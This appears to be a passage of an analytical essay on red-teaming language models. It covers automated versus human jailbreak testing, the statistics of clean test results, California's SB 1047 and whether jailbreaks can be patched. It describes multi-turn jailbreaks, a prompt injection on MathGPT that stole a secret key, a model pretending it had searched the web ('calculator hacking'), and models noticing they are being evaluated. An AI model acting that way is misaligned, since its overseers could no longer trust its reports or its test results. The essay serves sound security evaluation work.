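A trial in 2026 avoided the problem of self-selection by having the same people work with and without an automated tool, ARES. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes how ARES writes opening questions, holds whole conversations with a model and rates them for risk. Faculty, the British AI company where Clarke works, built it with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Seven biology experts tested two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, using ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another. The researchers varied the order so that practice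 would not favour either method.

With ARES the experts generated hundreds of conversations, against a median of five per session by hand. This helps because, as Clarke notes, an expert may have as little as ten hours to cover a whole field of misuse. Risk scores generally rose with the tool, but Clarke singles out only "Willingness", or how far a model goes along with a dangerous request, as rising significantly on both models. A willing model can still give wrong or useless instructions, so this is weaker evidence that ARES uncovered more dangerous knowledge. The experts found manual work better for creative questions and context-dependent ones, and they had mixed confidence in the automatic ratings. With seven participants, the trial could easily have missed modest effects. It also tested experts using a tool, so it does not support removing the experts.

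### From single messages to trained attackers

Human testers once had a much clearer lead over automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) compared experienced testers at Scale AI with six automated attacks. Both tried to get models with added defences to give harmful answers to 240 requests. Up to three people tried each request, with 30 minutes each. On the three defences where the researchers ran both kinds of attack, the share of requests that got a harmful answer was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher for people than for all six automated attacks combined.

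But the human testers could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. Over 91% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. The study shows that conversations could break defences that had held against single messages, but it does not show how well software would have done if it could also hold a conversation. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two rates. A colleague of Tang's cited their work as a reason to pay more attention to conversations, and in October 2024 Haize Labs announced Cascade, an automated system for attacks over several turns.

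The same study supports the case for subject knowledge. Li and colleagues' testers, who had no technical background in biosecurity, struggled to recover biological information that a model's developers had tried to remove when they had only 30 minutes. The researchers then lifted the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. The testers still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points, so the software did not make up for the missing expertise.

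Gray Swan, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, supplied a fourth defended model for that study, and Scale AI's testers broke it on 70.4% of the requests. By 2026, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter was saying that the company's automated attacker, Shade, had become "quite a bit better" than people at breaking models. Chief executive Matt Fredrikson immediately narrowed the claim in the same interview, Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, saying that Shade finds more failures in a fixed amount of time on a specific set of tasks but is not yet superhuman.

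Neither man gave figures or said how many people had competed, and their company sells automated red-teaming. The claim is still credible, because software can make many attempts in the time a person takes to compose one. Nasr and colleagues found that people as a group needed fewer attempts than the automated search, so a contest with equal attempts could have a different winner from one with equal time. Time and cost are the more useful measures for a company that pays its testers by the hour, but the number of attempts matters more if the application locks out users after a few suspicious messages.

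### As models become more capable

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, predict that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, using methods that imitate human jailbreakers. An attack succeeded if it got a harmful answer to one of 50 requests within 25 attempts. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

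Let *a* and *t* be the exam scores of attacker and target, as fractions, and let *s* be the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. The typical relationship was

logit(*s*) = 1.73 × (logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)) − 0.79,

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The logit stretches differences near 0 and 1, so moving from 95% to 98% on the exam counts for more than moving from 50% to 53%. Panfilov and colleagues gave a human tester an assumed score of 89.8%. By their formula, this person would succeed on 31% of requests against a model with the same score, 11% against one scoring 95%, and 2% against one scoring 98%.

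No people took part in the experiment, and an exam score is a rough stand-in for skill at jailbreaking. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of how Meta had trained them. People also learn from one target to the next, which the simulated attackers did not do. The forecast is also for a single attacker. If 20 people each had an independent 11% chance on some request, at least one of them would succeed 90% of the time. Real testers tend to fail on the same hard requests, so the true figure would be lower, but a crowd should remain useful for longer than one person is forecast to.

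The forecast also applies to software. A search that relies on an attacking model of fixed ability should become less effective as the models it tests improve, just as a human tester would, so Tang's method needs attackers that improve too. Kolter said the most capable commercial models are extremely bad at automated red-teaming because their safety training makes them refuse. Panfilov and colleagues had to remove safety training from open models before using them as attackers. Gray Swan trains specialised models instead. Kolter said this takes a lot of data from skilled human testers, and the company gets some of it from prize contests it runs for a community of about 15,000 people.

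## What a clean result shows about readiness for release

Tang calls an application "essentially ready for production" once a search has used up its budget without finding a failure. He does not say how large the budget should be, and a smaller one makes a clean result easier to get. An application that fails once in every 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 randomly chosen conversations without a failure.

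### Ten thousand clean tests

The statistics are simplest when the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 conversations at random and the application handles them all correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%.

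Statisticians call this shortcut, dividing three by the number of tests, the rule of three. A rate of 0.03% means 300 failures in a million conversations. The true number could be far lower, but the test can't rule out 300. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by expected traffic, and warns that models with similar test scores can differ about tenfold in expected failures.

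Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a faulty model would pass. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. For one that fails once in 100,000, the chance is about 90%. Reducing the first model's chance to below 5% would take almost 30,000 tests.

Whether 300 failures in a million is acceptable depends on how serious they are. A bank might not tolerate 300 wrong loan offers, even if a shop would tolerate as many wrong answers about opening hours. Kaur gives a rule that takes the harm into account. Suppose a developer thinks an application is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. To justify release, a clean result must then be at least 100 times as likely from a safe application as from an unsafe one. If "unsafe"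 means failing once in 1,000 conversations and "safe" means failing half as often, that takes 9,204 clean tests, so 10,000 would be enough. But 10,000 would be far too few if "unsafe" meant failing once in 10,000 conversations and "safe" still meant half as often, because that takes 92,097.

### Why a guided search is different

The 0.03% bound holds only if each test is sampled independently from real use. The attempts in Tang's loop are not independent, and 10,000 of them might all be variations on a few failed ideas. Kaur therefore counts a whole guided campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains.

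Tang's argument that applications are brittle makes it harder to infer from a clean result that untested inputs are safe. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, quotes a similar argument that John Rushby made about ordinary software in 1992. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour varies continuously, but they can't assume the same of software. Böhme replies that modern statistics can extrapolate without assuming continuity. But the simplest methods need tests chosen independently of earlier results, and Tang's search uses earlier results to choose its next tests. If applications are as brittle as Tang says, he needs some other reason to trust the inputs his search never tried.

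One possible reason is that the search nearly always finds failures when they exist. Kaur gives the example of a search that reports a failure in 90% of unsafe applications and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result is then 0.90/0.10 = 9 times as likely from an acceptable application. For failures that occur once in 1,000 prompts, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. This supports Tang's case, since one skilled campaign could be as informative as thousands of routine tests. But if the search also reported failures in 85% of acceptable applications, a clean result would be only 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable one.

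A developer can measure the first of these rates by running the search on applications known to have the fault. A bank, for example, could remove a safeguard from a copy of its assistant and count how often the search detects the fault. Kaur says laboratories routinely build models that could serve this purpose but almost never report the result. Tang gave no such figure in his talk.

A rough substitute is the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, in which the automated search missed nine of the 29 scenarios that people broke, or 31%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an application can be broken, and a search with that miss rate and no false alarms finds nothing. The chance that it can be broken falls to

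(0.5 × 0.31) / (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 24%.

If the developer started at 90%, it falls only to 74%. The result is useful, but neither figure seems to justify calling an application "essentially ready" when attackers will target it.

Böhme also suggests deciding when to stop by estimating how likely the next test is to show new behaviour, which is better than stopping when the budget runs out. The tester sorts the results into kinds of behaviour and counts the kinds seen exactly once. If 10,000 tests produced 20 such kinds, the chance that the next test shows something new is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. If no test has failed yet, a failure would be something new, so the chance that the next test exposes one is estimated to be at most 0.2%. If tests are still turning up new behaviour when the budget runs out, there is more to find.

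Guided search biases this estimate too. *STADS* (2018), Böhme's fuller study of ordinary programs, found that the bias was largest in the first 12 hours of a campaign, when the fuzzer was finding many new paths through the code. A chatbot's replies are harder to categorise than code paths, so someone would have to decide what counts as a new kind of reply. The estimate also covers only failures that the search can trigger and the judge can recognise.

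### When real use differs from the tests

Even a perfectly random sample is weak evidence about users who behave differently from the people sampled. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless there is some reason to think the two groups are alike. Inputs that cause failures could be very common among customers but almost absent from the tests.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to make tests more like real use. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

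The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The main cause was a mismatch between the test set-up and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect match, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer who searches a test copy of an application for failures could make the same mistake, even if the inputs closely resemble those of real customers.

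They also acknowledge that a million simulated conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from small tests by estimating how likely each question is to produce a harmful reply, even if the model refused when asked, and then extrapolating from the riskiest questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. A developer could use this method to see how close an application came to failing, which a simple pass does not show. But the method assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will break that assumption.

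When models suspect they are being tested, their behaviour in use is harder to predict from any test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

### Tang on California's AI bill

In *Excerpt from the Leonard Tang interview*, Tang calls it "extremely fuzzy to try and quantify what is reasonable coverage" in testing. He complained that SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, called for testing without specifying how many prompts a tester should send. A couple of dozen prompts, he said, could determine whether a behaviour appeared at all. He expected whoever argued most loudly to decide how much testing was enough.

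His search budget has the same problem. If two dozen prompts can change the result, an application might pass a search that stops after 1,000 attempts but fail one that continues to 1,024. Tang could reply that a company may choose its own budget, while a law needs a standard that everyone can apply. That distinction is fair, but it means that a customer who is told an application is "ready" learns only that it passed a search as long as the company chose to run.

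Tang also complained that the bill did not say which kinds of harm to test for. This criticism is weaker. According to an August 2024 summary by 80,000 Hours, the bill applied to future models that cost at least $100 million to train, and to expensive modifications of them. Their developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or incidents causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to publish their safety test results and undergo a yearly audit.

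His deeper objection was to regulating the underlying model instead of the application. An AI companion might reasonably produce sexual content that would be out of place in a bank's assistant, so he wanted testing to fit each product and its users. He told The Cognitive Revolution that general rules also make models refuse harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a command on a computer. But he said a model should probably never produce some material, such as sexual abuse images of children. In *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary*, Trazzi (2025) says he cut from the film Tang's argument for regulating applications, though he considered it a valid criticism.

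Nathan Calvin, a policy lawyer who helped shape the bill, answered this kind of objection on 80,000 Hours, though he was not replying to Tang. He imagined a future model that could easily find ways to attack critical infrastructure. Its developer releases it for anyone to download, with a safeguard that someone can remove for very little money. Testing a bank's chatbot built on that model would not address this danger, because the danger comes from the model itself. Calvin also discussed how much testing is enough, saying that "reasonable care" is an established legal term whose meaning people would work out over time.

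Calvin has the stronger argument on the harms the bill covered. Tang's examples show that rules about ordinary content should depend on the product, but the bill was about catastrophes, and Tang's own exception concedes that some rules belong at the level of the model. His complaint about coverage is harder to answer, because a developer can't be sure what "reasonable care" requires until a court or regulator decides. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

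### After a search finds failures

Many searches will find failures, and the developer then has to decide what to do about them. Tang says the Hungarian bank patched the failures that Haize Labs found in its loan assistant and was then able to release it. He doesn't say what the patches were or whether a second search found no failures. The case suggests that the search helped the bank decide, but it doesn't show how the assistant behaved afterwards.

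Tang said OpenAI's staff often answered his company's messages within minutes while it was testing o1. Yet the jailbreaker Pliny broke the model within hours of its launch. When The Cognitive Revolution's host asked how this could happen after so much testing, Tang said he had "no idea" how OpenAI had used his company's findings. They might have gone into training or only served as a final check. Tang also said that some kinds of attack had worked very well on o1, and OpenAI released it anyway, so this is not a case of a clean result that proved wrong.

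Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-injection contest HackAPrompt, doubts that developers can repair such weaknesses. In *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, a December 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, he argued that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". He said programmers who fix a bug can be 99.99% sure it is gone, while people who try to fix a model can be 99.99% sure the problem is still there. He did not measure those percentages, but his reasoning is sound, because a model that learns to refuse one wording may still accept many others. A colleague of Tang's similarly said that training o1 to refuse Pliny's particular prompts would probably not generalise.

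Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, is just as critical of companies that sell automated red-teaming. In an account he admits is "somewhat speculative", such a company attacks a customer's model, alarms the customer with the results, and then sells them a guardrail, a second model that screens inputs and outputs. He says the attacks always work because every current language model is vulnerable, so the customer learns nothing new. He does not single out Tang. He also has a commercial interest, since his team offers courses and its own red-teaming services.

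"Always" is too strong, because the search in the paper Schulhoff co-wrote with Nasr and others sometimes failed, and he told Lenny's Podcast that automated attacks succeed in perhaps 90% of situations. But if nearly every model can be broken, a clean adversarial search probably means the search was too weak. This is a serious problem for Tang's claim about readiness. It matters less for Tang's general fuzzing, because Schulhoff's argument is about attackers, and Schulhoff treats invented facts and mathematical errors as separate problems.

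Schulhoff does recommend testing the places where a model connects to other software, because fixes there can last. His example is MathGPT, a website that solved users' maths problems by having a model write code and running it on the site's own server. Someone got the model to write code that stole a secret key. Running the code in an isolated container would have protected the server even if people could still trick the model. The Hungarian bank's patches are more likely to have lasted if they limited what the assistant could do than if they only added instructions to behave better.

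Repairs to the model can still be worthwhile even if they leave some weakness. One of Tang's colleagues argued on The Cognitive Revolution that making misuse ten times harder reduces the risk even if misuse remains possible. Suppose each message an attacker sends has an independent 5% chance of working, and the application locks the account after 20 messages. The attacker succeeds 64% of the time. If repairs cut the chance per message to 0.5%, the attacker's success rate falls to about 10%. Schulhoff said on Lenny's Podcast that Anthropic's defences had made it much harder to get information about chemical, biological and similar weapons from its Claude models, though people could still do it in under an hour.

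Searching also helps a developer decide what to repair first. If 200 of 250 failures depend on the same trick, such as writing the request in code, a defence against that trick will do more good than 200 separate patches. The developer then needs to search again with new examples, since the old ones show only whether the model has learned to refuse those prompts. The protection is weaker when attackers share what they find, because others can copy a working jailbreak once it has been posted.
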